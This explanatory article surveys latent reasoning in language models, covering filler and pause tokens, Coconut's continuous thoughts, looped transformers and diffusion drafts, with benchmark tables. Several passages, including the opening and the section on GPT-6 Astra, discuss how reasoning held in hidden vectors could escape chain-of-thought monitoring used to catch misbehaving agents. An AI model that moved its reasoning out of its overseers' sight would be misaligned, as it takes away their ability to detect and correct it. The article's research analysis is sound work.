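# Latent reasoning: how language models compute without writing their steps down

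## What does it mean to reason without writing the steps down?

Latent reasoning is extra computation that a language model does while answering a question, without writing the intermediate results as readable text. On hard problems, most current models instead write a chain of thought (CoT), a series of intermediate steps in ordinary words, and read it back before they answer. Latent methods keep the steps in the vectors of numbers inside the model, or run the model's layers more times. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual reasons for using these methods: writing is slow, many of the words serve only grammar and continuity, and turning a rich internal state into a word loses detail. The worry is that latent reasoning could make it harder for companies to catch AI agents misbehaving, because they monitor written reasoning to do this and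 nobody can read a vector the way they read a sentence.

### How a transformer produces a token

The transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of these models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first uses a table to replace each token with an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a position in the text take in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. A position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

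The model returns to words only after its final layer. It multiplies the final hidden state *h* at the last position by an output matrix *W*, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Lapras* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning about time series, writes this step as *p* = softmax(*Wh*/τ), where the temperature τ sets how strongly the most likely tokens dominate. A sampler draws one token from *p* and appends it to the text. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the model runs another to produce the next token.

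The model stores results from earlier positions in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In each layer's attention step, every position produces a key, which later positions use to compute how relevant it is to them, and a value, which is the content they take from it. For each layer, the cache holds a matrix of keys and a matrix of values, each with one row per token so far. Later positions can therefore use what earlier positions computed as well as the tokens themselves. This happens within each layer, so layer 10 at a new position uses the keys and values that layer 10 produced at earlier positions.

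### Why a written step helps

Information in this design moves up through the layers and rightward through the cache. It never moves down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, build their analysis on this point. The number of steps that can happen one after another before a token comes out has a ceiling set by the number of layers. A longer prompt adds work side by side but leaves the stack as tall as before. (Complexity theorists have turned this into proofs that transformers of bounded depth cannot solve certain problems without a chain of thought.)

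A small sum shows how the number of layers limits what a model can compute in a single pass. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 4 lamps and 2 boxes of 5 lamps, and sells every lamp for $2. Working out the total takes three rounds of arithmetic. The first finds the two products, 12 and 10, which don't depend on each other. The second adds them to get 22 lamps, and the third doubles that to get $44. Real models can do all three rounds in a single pass, but imagine a toy model with only enough layers for two. If it has to give the total straight away, it reaches 22 at its last layer and has none left for the doubling.

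If the toy model writes "22 lamps" first, the token "22" goes back in at the bottom as an embedding, with the full stack above it again, and the doubling takes one round. Chain of thought works in basically this way. Each written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so a model that writes a hundred tokens can string together up to a hundred passes without changing its weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an ordinary transformer has no other route from later layers to earlier ones. They define opaque serial depth as the longest run of steps between two human-readable points.

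### What sampling throws away

This route carries little information, because the top layer produces a vector of thousands of numbers but only the identity of one token returns to the bottom. Suppose the toy model gives "22" a probability of 0.6 and "23" a probability of 0.3. If the sampler draws "22", the next pass receives the same embedding as it would if the probability had been 0.99, so its input doesn't include the runner-up or the margin between the two.

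*Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) states that a sampled token can carry at most log *V* of information about the model's scores, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The paper also ranks this limit below the entropy of the continuous scores. That comparison is less secure, because entropy for continuous quantities has no fixed zero, but the limit does not depend on it. Some of the detail missing from the token remains in the cache. If traces of "23" formed in the middle layers, later positions can still use them in those layers or higher ones, but they cannot take the finished state as input to the first layer.

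*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares the information capacity of a token with that of a hidden state. A token can hold about 15 bits, enough to pick one item from a vocabulary of roughly 32,000. A hidden state can hold about 40,960 bits, or 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each. The ratio of about 2,700 to 1 is easy to misuse.

The comparison covers only one step of each kind. A written solution has many steps, and 10,000 tokens at 15 bits each could carry 150,000 bits, more than three such vectors could. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* that the true figure for prose is much lower, because grammar makes words predictable. They also note that a hidden state of *d* numbers holds at most *d* times the bits that the model can reliably distinguish in each number. That may be far fewer than 16 bits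 per number, and some of what the state holds may be noise.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a vector's capacity a language model can use. The researchers kept a language model's weights fixed, put one adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the vector has 2,048 numbers and can theoretically hold 32,768 bits. The best vectors removed about 2,100 bits of the model's uncertainty about passages from books, which is about 6 percent of the theoretical capacity but still more than a hundred tokens' worth. However, the researchers had to search for a separate vector for each text. Encoders that compress text into vectors in a single pass usually fit no more than about ten tokens into each vector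 without loss.

The experiment shows what a model can read from a vector, but a latent reasoner also has to write one. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which compresses the output of software tools into vectors for AI agents, likewise qualifies its capacity formula by saying that the usable information depends on how well one component encodes it and another reads it. Models don't learn to do this automatically. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small early model, a series of latent steps and trained it on grade-school mathematics with only the final answers as a guide. Despite the capacity of those latent steps, the model did no better than a version with no intermediate steps.

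### Four places to put the extra computation

Latent methods differ in where they spend the additional work, and the lamp problem comes out differently under each.

The simplest change is to give the model more positions. A developer can insert filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, or train a special pause token for the purpose. The dots carry no information about lamps, but each one adds a column of hidden states. One filler position can compute 12 while its neighbour computes 10, and a later position reads both through the cache and adds them. The toy model still fails to double the result, because the fillers go through the stack side by side, once each, and nothing returns to the bottom. Zhu and colleagues classify the method as recurrence and describe it as adding iterations. That description is loose, because fillers give a model more room for parallel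 computation but don't add the depth the toy model needs.

Feeding a vector back into the model adds depth. In Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues published in 2024, the final hidden state, called a continuous thought, replaces a token's embedding as the next input. The toy model's first pass ends in a state that encodes 22, the second pass starts from that state and doubles it, and the model writes "44" without having written "22". In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, a written step is Decode(Transform(*x*, *S*)), where *S* is the stored context, and a latent step is Transform(*z*, *S*), which omits the decoding. *Lapras* notes that a single thought can represent several candidate tokens at once because no token is sampled between steps. Soft tokens also belong in this group, since the next input is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities.

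A looped transformer, also described as having recurrent depth, reuses its layers instead. The hidden state goes through the same block of layers more than once, at the same position, before the model produces a token. The toy model gets to 22 on the first pass and 44 on the second. The text doesn't get longer, which is the main difference from a continuous thought. In the simplest version, every token gets the same number of passes, however hard it is. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) describes a current example, the openly released Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends each position through its 22 layers twice. That makes 44 layer applications with the weights of 22 layers.

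The last option is to revise a whole draft. A text diffusion model starts with a masked or noisy version of the complete answer and improves all of it over several passes. For the lamp problem, its draft might have two blanks, one for the number of lamps and one for the money. The first pass fills in 22 lamps and a poor guess of $40. The second pass uses the 22 to change the guess to $44. An ordinary model writes from left to right and cannot change a token it has already written. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma, a relative of Google's Gemma models, revises its draft up to 48 times but usually stops after 12 to 16. Whether this counts as latent is debatable, since people can inspect the drafts between passes. The paper calculates the model's serial depth twice, once counting the drafts as readable and once as unreadable.

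Designs can also combine these. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses full-bandwidth transformers, which write ordinary tokens and pass a continuous vector forward alongside them. It also discusses abstract chains of thought, made of discrete tokens that are added to the vocabulary in training and have no meaning in human language. The paper distinguishes steps by whether they pass through tokens that got their meaning from ordinary text. Steps carried by the forwarded vector, the added tokens, continuous thoughts or soft tokens do not.

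Research on latent reasoning began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2016 Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time, which lets a recurrent network take more steps on some inputs than on others. The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied the idea to depth, repeating a layer until a running score passed a threshold. Pause tokens followed in 2023 and Coconut in 2024, and in 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a recurrent-depth language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Nanbeige4.2-3B came out in July 2026. Early that September, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built recurrent depth into part of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

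### Latent reasoning and hidden reasoning

Some of the alarm over Astra conflated reasoning that a model never writes with reasoning that a company does not show. OpenAI has withheld the raw chain of thought from users since its o1 model of September 2024, a decision that the developer Simon Willison criticised at the time in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for developers, the model writes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which take up space in its context and appear on the customer's bill. The customer can ask for a summary but cannot see the tokens. This is still written reasoning, because the model samples it one token at a time and OpenAI can read all of it. If the model used a continuous thought or a second pass through the layers instead, OpenAI itself would have only vectors to look at.

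Astra appears to do both. It still writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model lists monitoring of those chains among its internal safeguards. If the report is right, Astra also does some looped computation before each token. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Every transformer computes in hidden states before each token, so a model with a few loops differs from an ordinary one only in degree. A model that fed back continuous thoughts for thousands of steps would be a different case, because the unread part of its computation could grow as long as the reasoning itself.

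## Do pause and filler tokens help a model think?

Pause and filler tokens are the easiest form of latent reasoning to implement, because they lengthen the prompt without changing the model's design. In early tests, they didn't help unless researchers had trained the model to use them. Some large models released since 2024 benefit without this training, sometimes scoring ten or more points higher on arithmetic and competition maths.

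### Wider but not deeper

*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect in terms of width and depth. A prompt of *K* tokens gives the model *K* hidden states per layer before it predicts the next token, and *M* extra tokens raise that to *K* + *M*. With a 100-token prompt and 24 layers, ten pause tokens raise the number of layer operations from 2,400 to 2,640. Each extra token can attend to a different part of the prompt and is processed separately by the feed-forward part of every layer.

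As in the lamp problem, the extra operations from pauses run in parallel, so the longest chain of dependent steps is still 24 layers, whether the prompt contains ten pauses or a thousand. By contrast, Goyal and colleagues put the depth of written reasoning at roughly *M* × *L* steps for *M* written tokens and *L* layers. But pauses are faster than written tokens because the hardware can process them all at once.

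### Pauses learned in training

Goyal and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on ordinary web text. For the pause versions, they scattered a special token through the text, at about one position in ten, and never scored the model on predicting it. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, either normally or with 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer, which makes four combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning. The table gives the larger model's scores. Where fine-tuning included pauses, the score is for the better of the two pause counts.

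| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (grade-school maths) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a last word) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Web Questions (fact recall) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Natural Questions (fact recall) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
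| CoQA (questions about a text) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| PhysicalIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Pauses in both stages gave the best score on eight tasks, but the gains were very uneven. The gain on SQuAD was by far the largest, and it disappeared in the smaller model. On GSM8k, the task closest to what people usually mean by reasoning, the score rose by one point, but scores varied by nearly a point between fine-tuning runs, and the model still got more than nine in ten problems wrong. This is decent evidence that pauses help a small model find things in a passage, but weak evidence that they help it reason.

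Pauses introduced only at fine-tuning had little effect, and on GSM8k they hurt slightly. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, so it can't make full use of pauses added later. They did not test this directly, though some of their other results are consistent with it. Adding plain dots to the ordinary model's prompts gave no gain. Models that had pauses in pretraining but not afterwards improved clearly on only two tasks, so most of the benefit must come from computation during the pause rather than from better weights.

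### Teaching a small model to use dots

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) looked for a problem suited to filler tokens and studied what a model must see in training to be able to use them. Their main task, 3SUM, asks whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three strings qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero.

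The number of triples grows with the cube of the list's length, so a small model can't check them all at the list's own positions. Dots make the check manageable. At each dot, the model can add one pair in one layer and look in the next layer for a third entry that completes the triple. It can do this at all the dots in parallel, then check at the answer position whether any of them produced a match.

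The researchers trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of 12 three-digit entries, it scored 100 percent with dots and 66 percent without them, which is close to guessing. The version without dots had trained for five times as many steps. On lists of six, the model could learn the task with or without dots. To check that the model was using the dots to compute, the researchers froze the lower layers and retrained only the last attention layer on fewer dots. Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of dots and reached 98 percent with 60 percent of the dots.

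The model needed very specific training data to benefit from the dots. Half of the examples had dots, and the other half wrote out the sum of every pair in a fixed order. When trained on dots alone, the model stayed at about 71 percent accuracy on lists of 14, no better than a model without dots. When the written examples instead solved the problem serially, with later steps depending on earlier results, they didn't improve the model's performance with dots in eight of nine runs.

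Models have trouble learning to use filler because training can't directly correct the steps that dots replace. If the model writes a wrong pair sum, it gets an error signal at that token, but if it computes a wrong sum while writing a dot, the only error signal comes from the final true-or-false answer. Most written human reasoning is serial, so ordinary text looked like poor material for learning to use filler.

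### Large models that use filler untaught

Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, also found no benefit for the commercial models of the time: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. A fixed, meaningless string gives a model no information about the question, and a reader replying to Sachan's post argued that filler should therefore be neutral at best. But filler also gives the model extra computation, which could help even without new information.

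Two years later, Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, got a different answer. He showed each model ten solved examples, told it to answer with only a number, and added either a count from 1 to *N* or more copies of the problem after the question. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.2 percent with neither addition, 51.0 percent with a count to 300, and 51.2 percent when the prompt contained the problem five times. Dots and lorem ipsum worked about as well as numbers. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to show a measurable gain from repeats, so the ability had existed for well over a year before anyone reported it.

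Greenblatt's second test used generated arithmetic with five to seven operations per problem, and there the models differ much more:

| Model | Question once | Filler (count to 100) | Question 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
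| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested counting tokens on 13 models and found a similar spread of results. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on arithmetic and 10.0 on four-digit multiplication, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 1.8 points on arithmetic and gained 7.3 on multiplication. The largest gain was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic. But the researchers could not insert filler into that model's reply themselves, and they warn that selection effects may distort the figure.

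In September 2026, researchers tested filler on GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that reportedly loops some of its layers. They set reasoning effort to low and confirmed that the model used no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the roughly 71,000 samples. On competition maths, Astra scored 77.1 percent without filler. A count to 10 added 2.1 points, a count to 100 added 9.5, and a count to 500 added 12.4, with a 95 percent interval of 10.0 to 14.6. The count to 500 therefore removed more than half of the model's errors. Counting to 1,000 brought no further improvement.

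Little of this carried over to other tasks. A count to 500 added 3.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 3.7 on a hashing task where Astra started at 20.4 percent. Scores on three reasoning tasks barely changed, but Astra already scored 99 percent or more on them, so they had almost no room to rise. On 106 numeric questions about strategic scheming, accuracy fell by 14.2 points with a count to 10 and by 3.8 points with a count to 500, though the smaller drop could be chance. If the amount of filler were the problem, the longer count should have lowered accuracy more, so my guess is that the ​change to the prompt itself confused the model.

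### What the filler positions do

A higher score with 300 filler tokens doesn't by itself show that the model used them to work on the problem. Telling the model to expect filler might be enough to raise the score, for example. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 to expect filler and then leaving it out. The model scored 45.8 percent, about the same as the baseline, while filler without any explanation gave 50.4 percent. So the tokens themselves raised the score, at least for that model.

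*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides the best evidence that models compute something at filler tokens. It studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. Filler helped when it came after the question and had no effect when it came before, as we would expect if filler tokens help only when they can attend to the question.

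The researchers then applied the model's output matrix to hidden states at the filler positions, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which tokens scored highest. The first atomic number appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

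A value can be present in the filler without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues also took the cached keys and values at 100 filler dots from one problem and put them into the run of another that differed only in the fact to recall. The first problem's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. The filler therefore influences the result, but swapping it usually isn't enough to make the model give the first problem's answer.

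Computation at the filler positions can't fully explain the gain in every model. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to any earlier text, and the gain remained on multiplication without worked examples, even though those positions could not compute anything about the question. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens may change how attention is spread or shift the answer to a more favourable position. Filler can also lower a model's accuracy. Lists of animals or colours cut the multiplication score of Qwen3.5-397B from around 90 percent to almost zero, because the model dropped the short answer format and wrote long replies. Gemini 3 Pro's collapse on arithmetic in Greenblatt's test might have a similar cause, but nobody has shown that.

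It is also unclear how large models learned to do this, given how much help the small 3SUM model needed. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither produced a benefit that lasted at test time. Model size may be part of the explanation, since Goyal and colleagues saw gains on fewer tasks in their smaller model and suggest that it lacked the capacity to use the extra positions.

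### Does repeating the question work differently?

Repeating the problem adds positions, as filler does, but it may help for a second reason. A transformer's attention can't use later words, so the model processes the opening words of a problem without information from the rest of it. In a second copy, every word comes after a complete statement of the problem. One commenter on Greenblatt's post described this as effectively letting the model attend forward.

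There is some evidence that repeating the problem helps because the model can reread it. Repeats helped in several cases where filler did not, including GPT-5.2 on arithmetic and Qwen3-235B on the competition problems, where repeats raised accuracy from 31.6 to 35.8 percent and filler only to 32.7. Most of the gain also comes from the second copy. In Greenblatt's full run on arithmetic, Opus 4.5 rose from 46.2 to 55.1 percent with two copies and then only to 60.4 with ten. But if rereading were all that mattered, the third copy should have added almost nothing, and it added 3.4 points. The strongest Claude models also score nearly the same with repeats as with filler, which suggests a shared cause. I think the most likely explanation is that repeats provide both a second reading and more room to compute, and that weaker models can use only the second reading.

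### Why extra width can help with serial problems

Greenblatt's results left open whether filler helps with anything besides arithmetic, but Brauer and colleagues found that it does. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61 to 70 percent on questions such as what the last letter of an Indian state's capital is. Their largest gain, from 31 to 61 percent, is surprising because it came on systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before, and filler adds no depth to the model's computation.

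The decoded hidden states showed the intermediate values in the same layer order as in a run without filler, but spread over more positions. In written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This comparison was made by eye on a single task. It fits the idea that these models often run out of width before they run out of layers, and that on such problems more width would help until the number of layers becomes the limit.

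## How can a model use its own hidden state as the next thought?

Filler tokens give a model more room to compute but no more depth. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) added depth by feeding a model's final hidden state back in as its next input. The method, Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), roughly doubled a small model's score on grade-school maths compared with answering directly, but written reasoning still scored higher. Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on a graph-search task, though most of that lead seems to come from the training schedule rather than the continuous thoughts.

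### Switching between words and vectors

Coconut changes only what the transformer receives as input at the next position. In language mode, the input is the embedding of the token the model has just picked, as usual. In latent mode, it is the model's final hidden state *h*. GPT-2, the model in the main experiments, needs no converter because its hidden states and embeddings both have 768 numbers. The final normalisation layer also keeps the values in *h* from getting too large.

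The model answers a question in four steps:

1. It reads the question, followed by a marker that opens latent mode.
2. The final hidden state at the marker becomes the first continuous thought and goes in at the next position.
3. The model runs a forward pass there, using the question and any earlier thoughts through the cache. The final hidden state becomes the next thought, and this repeats for a set number of thoughts.
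4. A second marker closes latent mode, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

If the opening marker is at position *i* and there are *n* thoughts, the inputs are *e*(*x*₁), …, *e*(*x*ᵢ), *h*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₊₁, …, *h*ᵢ₊ₙ₋₁, followed by the closing marker's embedding. Each thought adds a pass through every layer, so six thoughts in the 12-layer GPT-2 increase the longest chain of dependent layers before the answer from 12 to 84.

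### Where the training schedule comes from

An ordinary model has never received its own hidden states as input, and no dataset lists the right vector for a reasoning step. To address this, Hao and colleagues adapted stepwise internalisation, a method from Deng, Choi and Shieber's *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). It teaches models to do without written steps by gradually removing those steps during training.

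Training starts with a model that can already write the full chain. For 12 × 34, with the digits of every number reversed, the chain is "8 4 + 0 6 3" (48 + 360) and the answer is "8 0 4". The next stage removes the first "8" from the chain, the stage after that removes the "4", and so on until the model has to go straight from the question to the answer. If *x* is the question, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are the tokens of the chain and *y* is the answer, the loss after removing *s* tokens is −log *P*(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*). In the experiments, *s* usually rose by eight per epoch (one pass through the training data).

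Training fails easily under this schedule. Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser whenever they removed more tokens, because it carries running statistics from the old loss. They also removed extra tokens early in about 2 percent of cases, to make the change to the next stage less abrupt. When they left out either measure, accuracy on seven-digit multiplication fell to zero and didn't recover. Removing 16 tokens per epoch also failed. Of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed.

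When internalisation worked, GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99 percent accuracy. The same model got none right after direct training on questions and answers. The typical written chain for this task has 246 tokens, and the internalised model ran 11 times faster than one that wrote it out. It still had to write the product one digit at a time, which gave it several passes through the network. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) analysed a two-layer model that had learned four-digit multiplication this way. The first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier positions, and the second layer retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer.

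On GSM8K, the gains were smaller and depended on the model. GPT-2 Small scored 30 percent after internalisation, against 13 percent with direct training and 41 percent with written steps. The larger Mistral 7B scored 51 percent after internalisation, against 38 and 68 percent. Phi-3 3.8B hardly benefited, scoring 31 percent against 28 percent with direct training and 74 percent with written steps.

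Strictly speaking, an internalised model doesn't do latent reasoning, because it gets no extra computation before it starts its answer. Coconut also removes the written steps gradually, but replaces them with continuous thoughts.

### One problem through every stage

Take a simpler version of the lamp problem, in which a shop has 3 boxes of 4 lamps and 10 loose lamps, and sells every lamp for $2. The written solution has three steps. On GSM8K, Hao and colleagues replaced each step with two continuous thoughts, so training on this problem goes as follows:

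| Stage | What follows the question | Text that counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 4 = 12; 12 + 10 = 22; 22 × 2 = 44; answer 44 | All three steps and the answer |
| 1 | 2 thoughts; 12 + 10 = 22; 22 × 2 = 44; answer 44 | Steps 2 and 3 and the answer |
| 2 | 4 thoughts; 22 × 2 = 44; answer 44 | Step 3 and the answer |
| 3 | 6 thoughts; answer 44 | The answer |
| 4 | 6 thoughts; answer 44 | The answer |

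The model predicts each token of the remaining text from everything before it. In stage 1, it has to predict "12 + 10 = 22" although the number of boxed lamps, 12, no longer appears earlier in the text. If it gets the 12 wrong, the error signal flows back through both thoughts, since no sampling step interrupts it, and adjusts the weights that produced them. In stage 2, the model has to predict 22 first, so it has to do two steps without writing them down. In stage 3, it has to do all three that way.

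The loss excludes the question and the thoughts, so training doesn't directly push the first thought to copy "3 × 4 = 12". The thought only has to make the later text easier to predict, and Hao and colleagues argue that this could let the model find better representations than the human steps. The model could also compute the 12 at the second thought or at a later position.

Stage 4 makes no difference here, but it does for longer problems. The original lamp problem, with 2 boxes of 5 lamps instead of the loose ones, takes four written steps. After stage 3, the model still writes out the last step, 22 × 2 = 44. Stage 4 removes that step without adding any thoughts, so six thoughts have to cover four steps.

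The model trains for six epochs in stage 0 and three in each later stage, then stays in the last stage until epoch 50. The optimiser is reset at each change of stage, as in stepwise internalisation. Training is slow because *n* thoughts require *n* + 1 forward passes, which must run one after another.

### What Coconut scored

Hao and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K and two logic tasks about invented categories. In ProntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of rules, such as "every lorpus is floral". In ProsQA, which they built, the model must decide which of two categories someone belongs to. The rules form a branching graph with about 23 nodes and 36 links, and the model has to find a path through it. For both logic tasks, they trained the model with one thought per step and six stages after the initial one.

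The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Continuous thoughts count as tokens, but pause tokens don't. All results are from GPT-2.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| No reasoning | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
| Pause tokens | 16.4 (2.2) | 77.7 (3.0) | 75.9 (8.2) |
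| Internalised reasoning | 30.0 (2.2) | 99.8 (3.0) | 98.2 (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 (8.2) | 52.4 (9.0) | 76.1 (14.2) |
| Curriculum with no thoughts | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |
| Curriculum with pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) repeated the experiments and reproduced Coconut's main results, with scores of 34.2, 99.9 and 96.3 percent. On GSM8K, Coconut was about three times as fast as written reasoning, taking 0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26.

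The benefit on maths shrank in larger models. With one thought per step, Coconut raised Llama 3.2-3B from 26.0 to 31.7 percent on GSM8K, but Llama 3-8B only from 42.2 to 43.6. Hao and colleagues suggest that switching to vectors is harder for larger models because they have had so much training on language. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) ran the official Coconut code on Qwen2.5, a more recent small model, and found no benefit. Coconut scored 32.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 34.1 with no reasoning and 60.5 with written reasoning.

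### Why it leads on graph search and trails on arithmetic

One ProsQA question asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus, so the answer is lempus. But every terpus is also a fompus, and that branch soon reaches a dead end. A model that writes "fompus" first commits to that branch before it has worked out which one is right. Hao and colleagues saw a model in a similar position invent a rule that wasn't in the question.

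The Coconut paper argues that a continuous thought avoids the problem by keeping several branches open at once. Its evidence is an analysis of the thoughts as a search tree, which later papers, including *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), have challenged. Coconut's own results also give a reason for doubt, because two models with no continuous thoughts in which to keep branches open still did well on ProsQA. The model that went through the curriculum without them scored 95.5 percent, and the one that internalised its reasoning scored 98.2 percent, slightly more than Coconut.

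Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested this more directly by training Coconut normally and then removing its thoughts at test time. Accuracy on ProsQA fell only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent. So Coconut does outperform written reasoning, but mostly because its training curriculum gradually stops requiring the model to write out a path. The model can then do the search in an ordinary pass through its layers.

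In arithmetic, the thoughts do contribute. Coconut scored 34.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 21.6 percent for the same curriculum without thoughts and 24.1 percent with pause tokens. Aswal and colleagues found a similar gap, with 35.7 percent for Coconut and 26.4 percent for learned pause tokens. When they removed Coconut's thoughts, its score fell to 7.7 percent. That drop probably overstates how much the thoughts contribute, because the final training stages never prepared the model to answer without them.

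Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, explain the remaining gap to written reasoning by the build-up of small errors. Suppose a hidden state for 22 lamps is slightly off. If "22" is still the most likely token, writing it down replaces the faulty state with a clean embedding, and the error is gone from the next input. A continuous thought passes the error on. If each step adds random noise of variance σ² to each of *d* numbers, and the model scales existing errors by at most a factor *L*, their estimate of the expected squared error after *M* steps is

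*d*σ² × (1 − *L*²ᴹ) / (1 − *L*²).

When *L* is above 1, the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. When *L* is below 1, it levels off.

This mechanism is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. The comparison covers only errors too small to change the written token. Larger errors produce a wrong token, which also does lasting damage. Internalised reasoning has no chain of thoughts along which noise could build up, yet it trails written reasoning on GSM8K by even more than Coconut does. A simpler reason may be that six thoughts give the model far fewer passes than 25 written tokens. Accuracy did rise as Hao and colleagues increased the thoughts per step from zero to one and then two.

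### Training without the curriculum

When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained the model from the start to use all its thoughts and predict only the answer, the thoughts did not help. The model scored 14.4 percent on GSM8K, slightly below a model with no reasoning. On ProntoQA, where every answer is true or false, it scored 52.4 percent, close to chance.

As with the dots in 3SUM, the only error signal comes from the answer, and on GSM8K it has to train six consecutive vectors. The curriculum makes this easier because the first written step comes immediately after the newest thoughts. Chen and colleagues found that their answer-only training, which had failed on maths, also fell short on ProntoQA, while a latent model with supervised intermediate steps reached 97.4 percent.

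The model needs guidance from written steps during training, but there is more than one way to provide it. Zou and colleagues argue mathematically that a curriculum is necessary, because the states an untrained model produces are too far from those of valid reasoning. That conclusion is too strong if a curriculum means training in stages, because CODI distils written reasoning into continuous thoughts without them. CODI scored 42.3 percent on GSM8K with GPT-2 in tests by You, Liu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*.

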